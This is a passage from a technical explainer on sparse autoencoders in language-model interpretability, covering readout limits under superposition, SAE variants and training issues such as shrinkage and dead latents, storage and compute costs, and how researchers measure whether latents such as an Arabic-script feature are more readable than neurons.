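Nearly the same lower limit applies to on-off features when a bias and an increasing function such as ReLU follow the linear map. An increasing function never reverses the order of two readings, so if an input without a feature has a higher reading than an input with it, its reading is still at least as high after the ReLU. The earlier example, in which ReLU read two rare features from one dimension, is consistent with this limit. That readout had a small average error but failed whenever both features were active, and a guarantee for every set of active features has to cover that case.

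Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare sparse optimisation with a linear readout for a million features, of which 100 are active. Sparse optimisation needs about 920 dimensions and a linear readout about 20,000. A typical width for a language model, 4,096, falls between the two. The researchers set the unknown constants to 1 in both estimates, so the figures compare rates of growth and are a poor guide to the width a real model would need.

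Requiring success on every set of features is also very strict. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, analyses a set of active features that does not depend on the directions, which are random. The interference terms then mostly cancel instead of adding up, and a width of

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

is enough to keep every error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, if there is no noise and no value exceeds 1.

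For 131,072 features with 40 active, a permitted error of 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, this comes to about 5,500 dimensions. The random construction by Garg and colleagues would need about 360,000 dimensions to cover every set of 40 features at the same tolerance. That is more than one dimension per feature, so their guarantee has no practical use at this size. A linear readout of a real layer may therefore work on most inputs and fail on unusual combinations of features. Vompa calls the link to language models speculative, because the feature directions in those models need not be spread evenly.

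Ivanitskiy and colleagues study a simpler problem, in which each feature in x is either on (1) or off (0) and the readout ReLU(WᵀWx + b) only has to show which ones are on. If each feature is on independently with the same small probability, and the directions are evenly spread with small overlaps, the readout succeeds with high probability for up to roughly m/log n active features. If it must succeed for every set of active features, the limit drops to roughly √m.

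They found the exact limit for some arrangements. In 25 dimensions, 50 directions can be placed so that every pair has an overlap of 1/7 or −1/7. With k features active, interference can raise the reading of an absent feature to k/7 and lower the reading of a present one to 1 − (k − 1)/7. A single threshold is guaranteed to separate the two only if k/7 is smaller than 1 − (k − 1)/7, which holds up to k = 3. But in an example Ivanitskiy and colleagues plot, a threshold of 6/7 correctly picks out six active features, because their interference happens not to all add in the same direction.

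The restriction to on-off features matters because ReLU can miss a feature that is only partly on. In the colour example, when red and green are both at 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and ReLU correctly identifies red and green. With red still at 1 but green at 0.5, green's reading is 0 and ReLU misses it.

### Learning the dictionary

The feature directions in a trained language model are unknown. Classical dictionary learning starts with a guess, then alternates between solving for the sparse code of each recorded activation vector and adjusting the directions so that those codes reconstruct the vectors better. A sparse autoencoder learns the directions and how to compute the codes at the same time.

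1. **Collect activations.** Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, record the activation vector h at one layer for each token, and shuffle the vectors so that neighbouring tokens do not end up together. Bricken and colleagues used about 8 billion vectors for their one-layer model.
2. **Encode.** The SAE computes N readings, a = E(h − b) + c. Each row of the matrix E is the reading direction of one latent, and c holds one bias per latent. The vector b is the constant from the formula for the sparse feature vector.
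3. **Apply a nonlinearity.** In the basic version, z = ReLU(a), which sets every negative reading to zero.
4. **Decode.** The SAE rebuilds the activation vector as ĥ = b + Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary directions.
5. **Compute the loss and adjust.** The loss is L = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty on the latents, which are never negative. Gradient descent then changes E, c, D and b slightly to reduce the loss, and the process repeats on the next batch.

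Training uses no labels. The number λ balances the two terms, and a larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Researchers usually fix the length of every dictionary direction at 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve every latent and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty with the same reconstruction and a code that is no sparser.

The encoder's weights are separate from the dictionary's. As in the "cat" and "happy" example, the best direction for reading a feature may differ from the direction in which the network writes it. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the writing directions of all features are nearly the same. A linear map can still read each feature, because each feature's reading direction is almost perpendicular to the writing directions of the others. They say this helps clear up confusion about whether the encoder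 or decoder weights of an SAE are the "true" feature vectors.

### Why the L1 penalty shrinks values

The L1 penalty charges for the size of a latent as well as for its being active. Suppose that a single feature with value f is active and the dictionary contains exactly the right direction. If the latent has the value z, the loss is

(f − z)² + λz.

The loss is smallest at z = f − λ/2. With f = 1 and λ = 0.4, the best value for the latent is 0.8, although 1 would rebuild the vector perfectly. Any feature weaker than λ/2 gets a latent of zero. This effect, called shrinkage, makes the rebuilt vector systematically too short.

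The ReLU encoder adds to the problem. A latent needs a negative bias to zero out small readings caused by interference, but that bias also lowers real readings. If features are either on or off, a single scaling factor can correct this. Ivanitskiy and colleagues multiply the outputs in their 50-direction example by 7/3, which brings the active ones back close to 1. If feature values vary, no single factor works. For example, a bias of −0.3 turns 1.0 into 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.3, and restoring them would take factors of about 1.43 and 2.

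Three later versions of the SAE separate the decision about which latents are active from the estimate of how active they are:

- A **gated SAE** has two encoder paths. One decides which latents are on, and the other estimates their values. The L1 penalty applies only to the first path, so it no longer pulls the values down.
- A **TopK SAE** keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, and researchers choose the number of active latents directly.
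- A **JumpReLU SAE** gives each latent its own threshold. A reading above the threshold passes through unchanged, and one below it becomes zero. The penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their values.

The following invented example shows four readings on each of two tokens. On token A, the first two features are present and the other two readings are interference. On token B, only the first feature is present.

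| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |
| ReLU with a bias of −0.3 | 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 1.0, 0.6, 0, 0 | 1.0, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.4 | 1.0, 0.6, 0, 0 | 1.0, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK keeps a false reading on token B because it must activate two latents on every token, even a simple one. A common modification, BatchTopK, fixes only the average number over a batch, so a complicated token can have more active latents than a simple one. JumpReLU also allows this, but it would miss a feature that was really present at 0.3. It is also harder to train, because a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the number of active latents unchanged, so the gradient of the penalty with respect to the threshold is usually zero. Its designers at Google DeepMind work around this by estimating a gradient from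 readings close to the threshold.

None of these changes removes the interference. All three versions still select latents from one set of linear readings, so they tend to pick the wrong latent when an absent feature has a higher reading than a present one.

### Dead latents

Some latents stop activating on any input during training. If a latent's value before the ReLU is negative on every input, the ReLU always outputs zero, so small changes to the latent's weights don't affect the loss. Gradient descent therefore doesn't change those weights, and the latent stays dead. The same happens in a TopK SAE to a latent that is never among the k largest.

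Dead latents waste computation and make the dictionary smaller than it looks. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65 per cent of the 34 million latents were dead, compared with about 2 per cent of the 1 million latents in the smallest.

Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling: at intervals during training, they found inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly and pointed the dead latents towards them. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao, Tom Dupré la Tour and co-workers at OpenAI instead added a second loss term, which gives dead latents a gradient again by training them to reconstruct what the live ones miss. The team also initialised each latent's encoder and decoder weights to point in the same direction. With both changes, only 7 per cent of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent SAE trained on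 GPT-4 activations.

### One pass instead of a solver

An SAE encoder does roughly what ReLU(Wᵀh) did in the colour example, but with learned reading directions and biases. Researchers chose this single pass even though it recovered only one of the two colours in that example, while a solver recovered both.

An SAE uses a learned encoder instead of a solver to save computation. A solver starts from scratch on each activation vector and may need dozens of rounds, and training a dictionary involves billions of vectors. The encoder is trained once and then produces a code for any later vector immediately, an approach called amortised inference. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this as trading some precision for speed. The loss of precision is called the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual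 Concepts* (2026), this gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return the best sparse code for each vector.

The colour example shows why a standard encoder is not flexible enough. To give red its correct value whenever at most two colours are active, a single linear reading would have to ignore both green and blue. No direction in the plane is perpendicular to both. But the formula

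red = ReLU(h₁ + |h₂|/√3),

where h₁ and h₂ are the two entries of h, is always correct for such inputs. For h = (0.75, 0.433) it gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. An encoder with one more layer can compute it, because |h₂| = ReLU(h₂) + ReLU(−h₂). *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) cites evidence that multilayer encoders do recover codes better in practice, and that their latents are more interpretable.

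Another option is to keep the simple encoder and refine its estimate over a few rounds. Vompa tested two such designs against a TopK SAE. IHT-SAE starts from the encoder's first estimate, compares the rebuilt vector with h, adjusts all the latents together, keeps the largest, and repeats. MP-SAE is a learned version of matching pursuit that picks one latent at a time. All three SAEs had 32 active latents and a dictionary four times as long as the activation vector. Each round of IHT takes about as much compute as a full pass of the TopK SAE, and 16 rounds of IHT take as much as 32 rounds of matching pursuit.

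Both designs helped on CLIP, a model that links images and text. Matching pursuit and 16 rounds of IHT each explained 76 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 70 per cent for the TopK SAE. When Vompa replaced CLIP's activations with the rebuilt ones, CLIP's loss rose by 0.056 with TopK, 0.026 with IHT and 0.020 with matching pursuit.

The results for the language model Qwen3-4B were less uniform. Matching pursuit cut the rise in loss from 0.100 to 0.041, but 16 rounds of IHT increased it to 0.132. Vompa attributes the difference between the two methods to the distribution of latent values in the language model. A few were far larger than the rest, which suits a method that finds and subtracts the largest first. All the designs explained about 99.9 per cent of the variance in Qwen3-4B, so that measure did not distinguish them. The test covered only one layer of each model,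 using a dataset of simple children's stories for Qwen3-4B and one of pet photographs for CLIP.

A better solver helps little if the dictionary is wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues examined this using artificial data with known true directions. They trained SAEs on some combinations of features and tested them on new ones. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with 2, and 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. The SAEs recovered the features poorly on the new combinations.

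To find out why, they kept the SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, an iterative solver that minimises the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. This did not close the gap. But FISTA with the true dictionary recovered the features almost perfectly at every scale they tried. They concluded that the learned directions were the main problem. Classical dictionary learning found better directions in small cases, but it also failed when there were many features.

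Vompa later suggested that these failures on new combinations could come from the linear readings of a standard SAE. The experiment with the swapped encoder is evidence against that being the main cause, at least on artificial data. The two problems may still be connected, because an SAE learns its dictionary and encoder together, and a dictionary trained with a weak encoder may adapt to what that encoder can detect.

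The encoder also matters because a transformer's many layers can, in principle, carry out the same kind of repeated correction as a solver. A model might therefore store features so densely that its own later layers can separate them but a single linear reading cannot. Vompa raises this possibility, but nobody yet knows how much language models do this.

### What dictionaries cost

SAEs have few layers but can have many weights. With 131,072 latents on a residual stream of width 4,096, the encoder and the decoder each have about 537 million weights. An attention layer and an MLP layer of that width together have about 200 million, so the SAE has more than five times as many weights as the pair of layers whose output it encodes. Running it takes less compute than its size suggests, because the decoder only needs the directions of the active latents. However, the encoder has to compute values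 for all 131,072 latents on every token to determine which are active.

Training also requires a lot of storage if researchers save the activations first. At two bytes per number, one activation vector of this width takes up 8 kilobytes, so 8 billion of them take up about 65 terabytes. That is for one position in the model, and following a computation from layer to layer requires a separate dictionary for each layer.

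Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, contains more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs, which together have more than 30 million latents. They cover every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of the open language model Gemma 2, and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. Google DeepMind estimated that producing them took about 15 per cent of the computation used to train the 9-billion-parameter model, and that the stored activations took up about 20 pebibytes (about 22 million gigabytes).

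Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 for the newer Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It used about 110 petabytes of storage, and its dictionaries have more than a trillion parameters in total. Many of them use Matryoshka training, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Google DeepMind has made both suites freely available, so other researchers can study these models without training their own dictionaries. They still have to train a new dictionary for any other model, or for a layer that the suites leave out.

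## What does an entry of the sparse vector tell that a raw entry does not?

Because an SAE computes the sparse vector z from h alone, z holds no extra information about the input x. If I(x; h) is the average number of bits that h reveals about x, then

I(x; z) ≤ I(x; h).

In practice, the sparse vector z usually contains less information than the raw activation vector h, because many different values of h produce the same z. A researcher who reads z instead of h loses some information but can read the rest more easily.

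The tennis latent from the headline example makes information in h easier to access because training the SAE has already found the encoder weights needed to compute the latent. Anyone who knew those weights could compute its value from h without an SAE, but finding them is hard. The trained SAE therefore contains information about the network's activations in general, but none about this headline.

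How accessible a feature is also depends on the readout, as the example of two features on one axis showed. Shi and colleagues therefore define recoverability relative to a class of decoders, which can range from linear maps to any function. The most powerful decoder is not always the best for interpretation. Bricken and colleagues worried that an iterative solver might recover features the network itself cannot access. Their SAE's encoder has much the same form as an MLP layer, so the network could plausibly access any feature the encoder recovers.

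### The 2023 study

Bricken and colleagues made one of the first detailed comparisons of latents with neurons. They trained a one-layer transformer, with 512 neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream, on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. They then trained SAEs of many sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on the neurons' values. The one they studied most closely has 4,096 latents, of which 168 were never active on 100 million tokens and another 292 were active on less than one token in a million.

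This model was tiny even for 2023, and they chose it for three reasons. A small model probably has fewer features, so a small dictionary that takes little compute to train might cover them. The model itself also takes little compute to train, so they could train it for a very long time, which they hoped would give cleaner features. Finally, with only one layer, each latent has a nearly linear effect on the model's output, which makes that effect easy to calculate. They also trained a second transformer that differed only in its random starting weights, to see whether the same latents would appear again.

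One of the 4,096 latents, number 3,450, responds to Arabic script, which Farsi and Urdu also use. The researchers set out to show that it is active on most such text and almost no other text, that it affects the output in a matching way, and that no single neuron does the same. They chose this latent, and three others for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits), because simple rules can identify those kinds of text. These four are therefore favourable cases and give little evidence about the average latent.

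### One meaning per entry

The specificity of a latent is how often the property is present when the latent is active. To measure it over millions of tokens, Bricken and colleagues gave each string s a score,

log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) ),

which is positive if the string is more likely in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole. The probabilities are easy to estimate because Arabic characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character.

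Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which latent 3,450 is active. The latent may be somewhat more specific to Arabic than this suggests, because the score counts punctuation as non-Arabic even inside an Arabic sentence.

The researchers looked for the neuron whose values correlated best with those of the Arabic script latent over about 40 million tokens. This neuron, number 489, responds to a mixture of languages other than English, and Arabic script accounts for only a small fraction of its activity. It is also the best match for the Hebrew latent, with a correlation of only 0.1. The researchers also checked the 20 strongest examples for every neuron in the layer. Arabic script appeared in only one of these examples, and 18 of that neuron's other examples were in English. Someone who studied this network neuron by neuron would probably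 never notice that the network represents Arabic script.

A latent has one meaning only if its direction matches a single feature. If the direction is slightly off, the latent also responds weakly to other features. Bricken and colleagues suggest this may be why latents respond less consistently at low values.

A latent's meaning is also harder to check when no simple rule defines it. Templeton and colleagues could not use the Unicode method for abstract latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, so they had another language model rate how well the texts matched each label.

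### Few entries to inspect

Detecting Arabic script from the raw activations would require combining many neurons. In the dictionary direction for latent 3,450, the Arabic script feature, 27 neurons have an absolute weight of at least 0.1, and the three largest weights are all negative. The feature therefore partly lowers the activations of neurons that other features may be raising at the same time. In the sparse vector, the same feature is a single entry, and only a few entries are nonzero.

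A short list is useful only if it contains what matters. It always leaves out the reconstruction error, and making it shorter can also corrupt the entries that remain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (*Sparse but Wrong*, 2025) find that an SAE with too low an L0 mixes correlated features. For example, if texts about tennis often mention Wimbledon and the SAE can use only one latent for both, that latent may respond to either. Its activation would then be ambiguous, like that of a polysemantic neuron.

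### A zero that means absence

Because their network uses ReLU, many of its neuron values are also zero. In random samples of text, the average neuron was at zero 54 per cent of the time. But a neuron's zero is hard to interpret. If neuron 489 is at zero, its languages may all be absent, or one may be present while other inputs push the neuron's sum below zero. In the residual stream, almost no entry is exactly zero.

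We can safely conclude from a zero at latent 3,450 that the token is not in Arabic script only if the latent has high sensitivity, meaning that it is usually active when Arabic script is present. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's value and a yes-or-no version of the Arabic score was 0.74. This correlation measures sensitivity and specificity together, and it shows that the latent does not match Arabic script perfectly.

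The latent is often zero on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and latent 3,134 is active there instead. The tokeniser also splits some Arabic characters into two tokens. Latent 3,399 is active on the first token, and latent 3,450 only on the second. A reader must know about and check all of these latents to conclude from zeros that a text contains no Arabic script.

The other three latents had correlations of 0.8 (DNA), 0.55 (Hebrew) and 0.38 (base64). These figures reflect errors in the scores as well as in the latents. The base64 score also covers hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent. The DNA latent activated on sequences with spaces between the letters, which the DNA score did not cover.

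A zero can also be misleading because of how an SAE divides up a concept. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) gives the example of an SAE with one latent for birds and another for all other animals. On a text about sparrows, the second latent is zero. If that latent is labeled just "animals", a reader will wrongly conclude that the text isn't about animals.

### A size that means strength

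Only 25 per cent of the tokens on which latent 3,450 is barely active are in Arabic script, compared with 98 per cent of those on which its value is above 5. A higher value is therefore stronger evidence of Arabic script, and a reader who wants fewer false positives can ignore low values. A high value of neuron 489 is much less informative, because it could come from any of several languages.

Bricken and colleagues had a reason to expect this. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. In a one-layer model, a latent adds to the logits roughly in proportion to its value. Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, it would be useful for the latent's value to track the logarithm of how likely Arabic script is.

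Comparing the values of two latents takes more care. A value of 4 along a direction of length 2 changes the rebuilt vector as much as a value of 8 along a direction of length 1. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary, so they multiply each latent by the length of its direction before reporting it. Even then, equal values can have very different effects on the network's output, because later layers may be much more sensitive to one direction than the other. Shrinkage distorts the comparison further in a ReLU SAE.

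### A sum of separate contributions

*(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* gives a simple example of a sparse code for an activation vector. It writes the values of 2,048 neurons after the text "Let u be f(8). Let w" as 4 times a direction for the letter "w" plus 7 times a direction for "Let" followed by a variable name. From the two numbers and their labels, we can tell that the model is processing a "w" that names a new variable.

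The raw vector is also a sum, with one part for each neuron, but its parts have no separate meanings. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the property we want independent additivity. If e(z) is an explanation of the whole sparse vector and e(zᵢ) an explanation of latent i alone, then

e(z) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + … + e(z_N).

We can add explanations in words by listing the latents' labels together. Without this additivity, a reader would have to learn what the latents mean in combination, and 4,096 latents form more than 8 million pairs.

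Separate contributions also make it possible to experiment on one latent at a time. Bricken and colleagues did this in three ways for latent 3,450:

- **Calculating its effect on the logits.** They multiplied the latent's direction by the weights that lead from the neurons to the output. For most tokens the effect was close to zero. A small, separate group of tokens got a large boost, and these were mainly Arabic characters and parts of them.
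- **Ablation.** They subtracted the latent's contribution from the neuron values on every token and ran the rest of the model. It became worse at predicting Arabic script. The only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks that other scripts also use.
- **Pinning.** They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue by counting, and fixed the latent at its highest observed value. The text that the model then produced matched the latent's label.

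These results are good evidence that the latent is more than a pattern in the training text. The SAE learned only from the neurons' values, not from the model's output, so its training did not force the latent's effects on the output to match the texts that activate the latent. A latent in the second transformer also responded to Arabic script, and its values had a correlation of 0.91 with those of latent 3,450.

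In deeper models, each latent still contributes separately to the rebuilt vector, but the next nonlinearity can make one latent's effect on the output depend on which others are active. Changing two latents together may then do something that neither change does alone.

Knowing what each latent means may also not be enough to explain a layer. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* describes a thought experiment in which a listener is given a list of labelled features and the inputs on which each is active. The listener could then build a copy of the layer, choosing any nearly perpendicular directions for the features. But the copy would probably lose the circle in which real models arrange the days of the week, because the labels "Monday" and "Tuesday" do not show that the two directions are neighbours. Giving the listener the dictionary's directions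 would fix the copy, but Apollo Research does not accept this as an explanation, since nobody understands what a huge table of weights contains.

### Labels and searches

Once someone has labelled latent 3,450 "Arabic script", they can use the label on any text without studying the latent again. The best label for neuron 489 would be a list of languages, and a reader still couldn't tell from that label which of them is present.

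Anyone who reuses a latent's label on new texts assumes that the label is accurate and that the latent means the same thing there as in the texts the label came from. Apollo Research points out that even for the most monosemantic latents, it is hard to find descriptions with both high sensitivity and high specificity, and harder still to find descriptions that predict the latents' values.

Latents can also serve as an index to a collection of texts. A researcher runs the model and the SAE over the collection once and records where each latent is active. She can then look up every passage where a given latent is active, or where two are active together. An index of neurons would mostly return unrelated passages.

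How often a latent is active can also indicate how common its subject is in the data. One latent in the 2023 study responds to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE that appears in citations, and is active on 0.02 per cent of tokens. From this, Bricken and colleagues estimated that at least one token in 10,000 in the Pile is an abbreviation for a PLOS journal, which suggests that the collection contains a lot of scientific text.

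Sparse vectors also make it easier to say why two texts are similar, because we can list the latents that are active in both. The angle between two raw vectors gives only a single number for overall similarity.

These uses become less reliable when an SAE spreads one concept over several latents. The smallest dictionary in the 2023 study, with 512 latents, has one latent for base64. The dictionary with 4,096 latents has three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. A search using only one of the three would miss many base64 strings. One of the larger dictionaries has more than a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts, so two sentences that contain "the" might share none of these latents.

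### Readability as description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose measuring how concise an explanation is by its description length, the number of bits needed to send it. In their setup, the sender transmits the sparse vector for each token, and the receiver uses the dictionary to rebuild the activation vector. Among SAEs that rebuild the vectors equally well, they prefer the one with the shortest description.

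If each value needs 8 bits, the raw vector of 512 neurons in the 2023 study takes 512 × 8 = 4,096 bits per token. If 10 of the 4,096 latents are active, identifying them takes about 98 bits, because there are about 3.6 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 10 latents from 4,096. Their values take another 10 × 8 = 80 bits. The sparse vector therefore takes about 178 bits, less than a twentieth as many as the raw vector, even though it has eight times as many entries.

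This count leaves out the reconstruction error. Suppose the SAE misses 20 per cent of the variance, spread evenly over the neurons. The missing part of each value is then typically √0.2, or about 0.45, times as large as the value, so sending it with the same precision takes about 6.8 bits instead of 8. The missing parts of all 512 values would take about 3,500 bits. Together with the sparse vector, an exact description would need nearly 3,700 bits, only a tenth less than the raw vector.

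A fairer comparison allows both descriptions the same error. If the 512 values were independent and normally distributed, the shortest possible code that loses 20 per cent of the variance would need about 1.2 bits per value, or roughly 600 bits in total. On these assumptions, the sparse description is still less than a third as long, but most of the original saving came from accepting the error.

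The receiver also needs the dictionary. It has 4,096 directions of 512 numbers each, which take about 17 million bits, or 2 megabytes, at 8 bits per number. The sender has to transmit it only once, and at a saving of about 3,900 bits per token, the total saving exceeds the dictionary's size after some 4,300 tokens. For a human reader, the labels are the greater burden. Excluding latents that are never or almost never active, the dictionary has 3,636 latents to label, which would take about 600 hours at ten minutes each.

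For GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, Ayonrinde and colleagues use a simpler upper bound. If L0 latents are active out of N, and each value takes B bits, the description length is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ N).

They compare three ways to describe an activation vector, with 7 bits per value:

| Description | Active entries | Total entries | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vector | 768 | 768 | 5,376 |
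| Sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One latent for every possible 128-token text | 1 | more than 10⁶⁰¹ | 2,006 |

The 2,006 bits in the last row come from Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula. Their paper gives 13,993, which results from multiplying the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The sparse autoencoder has the shortest description with either figure. But as they acknowledge, it captures only 93 per cent of the variance, while the other two descriptions are exact.

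### Why sparsity is not enough

The last row of the table is an extreme case of sparsity. A more realistic version would have one latent for each training example. With 8 billion recorded activation vectors, the dictionary would have 8 billion directions, each a copy of one vector. Exactly one latent would be active on each example, and it would reconstruct the vector perfectly. No code that rebuilds every vector could have a lower L0.

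But this code explains nothing, because a latent could only be labeled something like "example number 4,817,202". Two texts about tennis would have no latents in common, so nobody could use the code to search for tennis or to learn what the two texts share. A new text would have no latent of its own and could at best be matched to the most similar training example.

This code looks very efficient per token, because naming one of 8 billion examples takes only 33 bits. But the dictionary, at 8 bits per number, takes up about 4 terabytes, as much as the original data. Ayonrinde and colleagues mostly ignore the dictionary's size, because the number of dictionary bits per token becomes tiny as the amount of data grows. That is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed size but not for one that grows with the data.

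They tested this on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different numbers of latents, chose settings that gave the same reconstruction error, and calculated each SAE's description length. Small dictionaries with many active latents learned dots and small fragments of digits. Very large dictionaries with few active latents learned nearly complete digits that resembled individual training images. The SAE with the shortest description length was between these extremes, and its latents were pen strokes that several digits share.

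This agrees with what most people would consider a good explanation of a handwritten digit, but it is one test on simple images, and the researchers judged the latents by eye. Bricken and colleagues had already looked for a similar measure for their language model and found that total information did not generally correspond to how interpretable the latents seemed. SAEs with hundreds of active latents and low reconstruction error could score better than sparser ones. Description length helps explain why a code can be too sparse, but it is not yet a reliable way to choose an SAE for a language model.

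A simple example can show when a combination of features is worth a separate latent. Suppose 10% of tokens are the word "the", 10% are in texts about physics, and the two are independent, so 1% of tokens are both. An SAE could use two latents, one for "the" and one for physics. Or it could use three that are never active together: "the" in physics, "the" elsewhere, and other words in physics. Both options reconstruct the vectors equally well if the direction for "the" in physics is the sum of the directions for the other two latents.

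The three-latent code is always sparser, with an average of 0.19 active latents per token instead of 0.20. To calculate the description lengths, Ayonrinde and colleagues use the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is the average number of bits needed to say whether a latent is on if it is on with probability p. Two latents take 2 × H(0.1), or 0.94 bits per token, and three take 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01), or 0.95 bits. The two-latent code is therefore slightly shorter, although it is less sparse. If "the" and physics occurred together on 8 per cent of tokens instead of 1 per cent, the three-latent code would take only 0.69 bits, and the extra latent would be worth having.

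Bricken and colleagues faced the same question about the many latents for "the" in their larger dictionaries. The L1 penalty may have created separate latents for combinations that the network represents as sums, but they suspect that the network represents some of these combinations separately. If it had only a feature for "the" and a feature for physics, it would have to predict the next word by adding a boost for words that usually follow "the" to a boost for words that are common in physics. A separate feature for "the" in physics allows a sharper prediction because it can boost the particular nouns that follow "the" in physics texts. The network might therefore use such a feature even when two latents would give a shorter description of its activations.

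## How much more readable are sparse features when this is measured?

Bricken and colleagues could check their Arabic-script latent against a simple rule, but most latents have no such rule. To find out whether a typical latent is easier to read than a typical neuron, researchers need a measure that works for any entry of either vector.

### Scoring a single entry

The most direct method is to show people texts on which an entry has a high value and ask what the texts have in common. The result depends heavily on which texts they see. Researchers often use the texts with the very highest values, which can make almost any direction look meaningful. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of a language model from Google, Tolga Bolukbasi and co-workers found that annotators saw patterns in the sentences with the highest values for random directions about as often as in those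 for single coordinates, but rarely in random sets of sentences. A coordinate could also seem to stand for different things in different collections of texts.

A word-intrusion test has a right answer, so nobody has to judge how convincing an explanation is. An annotator sees several words with high values on one coordinate, mixed with one that has a low value, and has to find the odd one out. For a coordinate that stands for tennis, the list might be "racket, serve, cheese, umpire, volley". If the high-valued words have nothing in common, the annotator can only guess, and is right about one time in five. But this test also covers only the top of the range, so a coordinate with one meaning at high values and several others at low values would pass.

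Both methods are slow, and some dictionaries have millions of latents. In 2023, Steven Bills and co-workers at OpenAI introduced an automated version. One language model reads texts on which an entry is active and writes a description of the entry. A second model, the judge, uses only this description to predict where the entry is active in other texts. The score measures how well these predictions match the entry's real values. A low score can mean that the entry has no single meaning, or just that the first model failed to find that meaning.

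All three methods mostly test whether an entry's high values have something in common. They hardly test sensitivity, so an entry can score well and still miss many cases that fit its description. Suppose a latent is labelled "tennis" but is active only on texts about men's tennis, which make up half of all tennis texts. The judge might see four texts on which the latent is active and ten random ones. If one text in 1,000 is about tennis, the chance that the random texts include one about women's tennis is about 0.5 per cent. The latent would therefore nearly always get a perfect score, although it misses half of all tennis texts.

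Real latents have gaps like this. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes a latent that is active almost only on apostrophes but misses many of them. A second latent covers words like "I'll" and a third covers words like "don't". To measure such gaps, a researcher has to collect or write texts that fit the description and count how many of them activate the latent.

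### Early comparisons

Word intrusion tests gave an early sign that sparse vectors are easier to read. In 2015, Manaal Faruqui and co-workers converted ordinary word embeddings, in which nearly every entry is nonzero, into longer sparse vectors. Annotators picked out the intruder, the word that didn't belong with a coordinate's top words, more often for the sparse vectors than for the original embeddings. But a word has the same embedding in every sentence, while a language model's activation vectors depend on context, so it was not obvious that the same approach would work on them.

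Cunningham and colleagues ran the automated test on the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-70M. For each entry, GPT-4 wrote a description based on five text fragments where the entry had high values. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the entry's value on every token of ten other fragments, five with high values and five random. The score is the correlation between predicted and real values, which is about 0 for a useless description and 1 for a perfect one.

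The scores varied widely between latents. One dictionary lists its latents in an arbitrary order. Among its first five, the latent for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and the one described as "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. The one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than no description.

The researchers scored 150 entries of each kind: latents, the stream's own coordinates, random directions, and the directions that PCA and ICA find. In the early layers, latents had by far the highest average score. ICA, the best alternative, matched them in layer 4, and in the final layer the latents scored only slightly higher. The latents may get worse in later layers, or the test may suit them less. Later latents tend to be more complex, and their effect on the model's output often explains them best, but the researchers did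 not show GPT-4 that effect.

The stream's own coordinates were no more readable than random directions. This agrees with the theoretical point that these coordinates are not special, and with what Bolukbasi and co-workers had found in BERT.

Two details of the test could have favoured the latents. Mixing high-value fragments with random ones makes prediction easier, because the values differ so much. When the researchers used only random fragments, all scores fell, but the latents still scored higher, especially in the early layers. A latent also has a bias, which can remove small values that a plain direction would keep. Cunningham and colleagues checked this separately and concluded that the bias did not cause the difference.

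They also varied the size of the dictionary and found similar scores even when it had fewer latents than the stream has dimensions, so latents can be readable even when the dictionary isn't overcomplete. A larger dictionary reconstructs more of the activation vector, using latents that are each about as readable.

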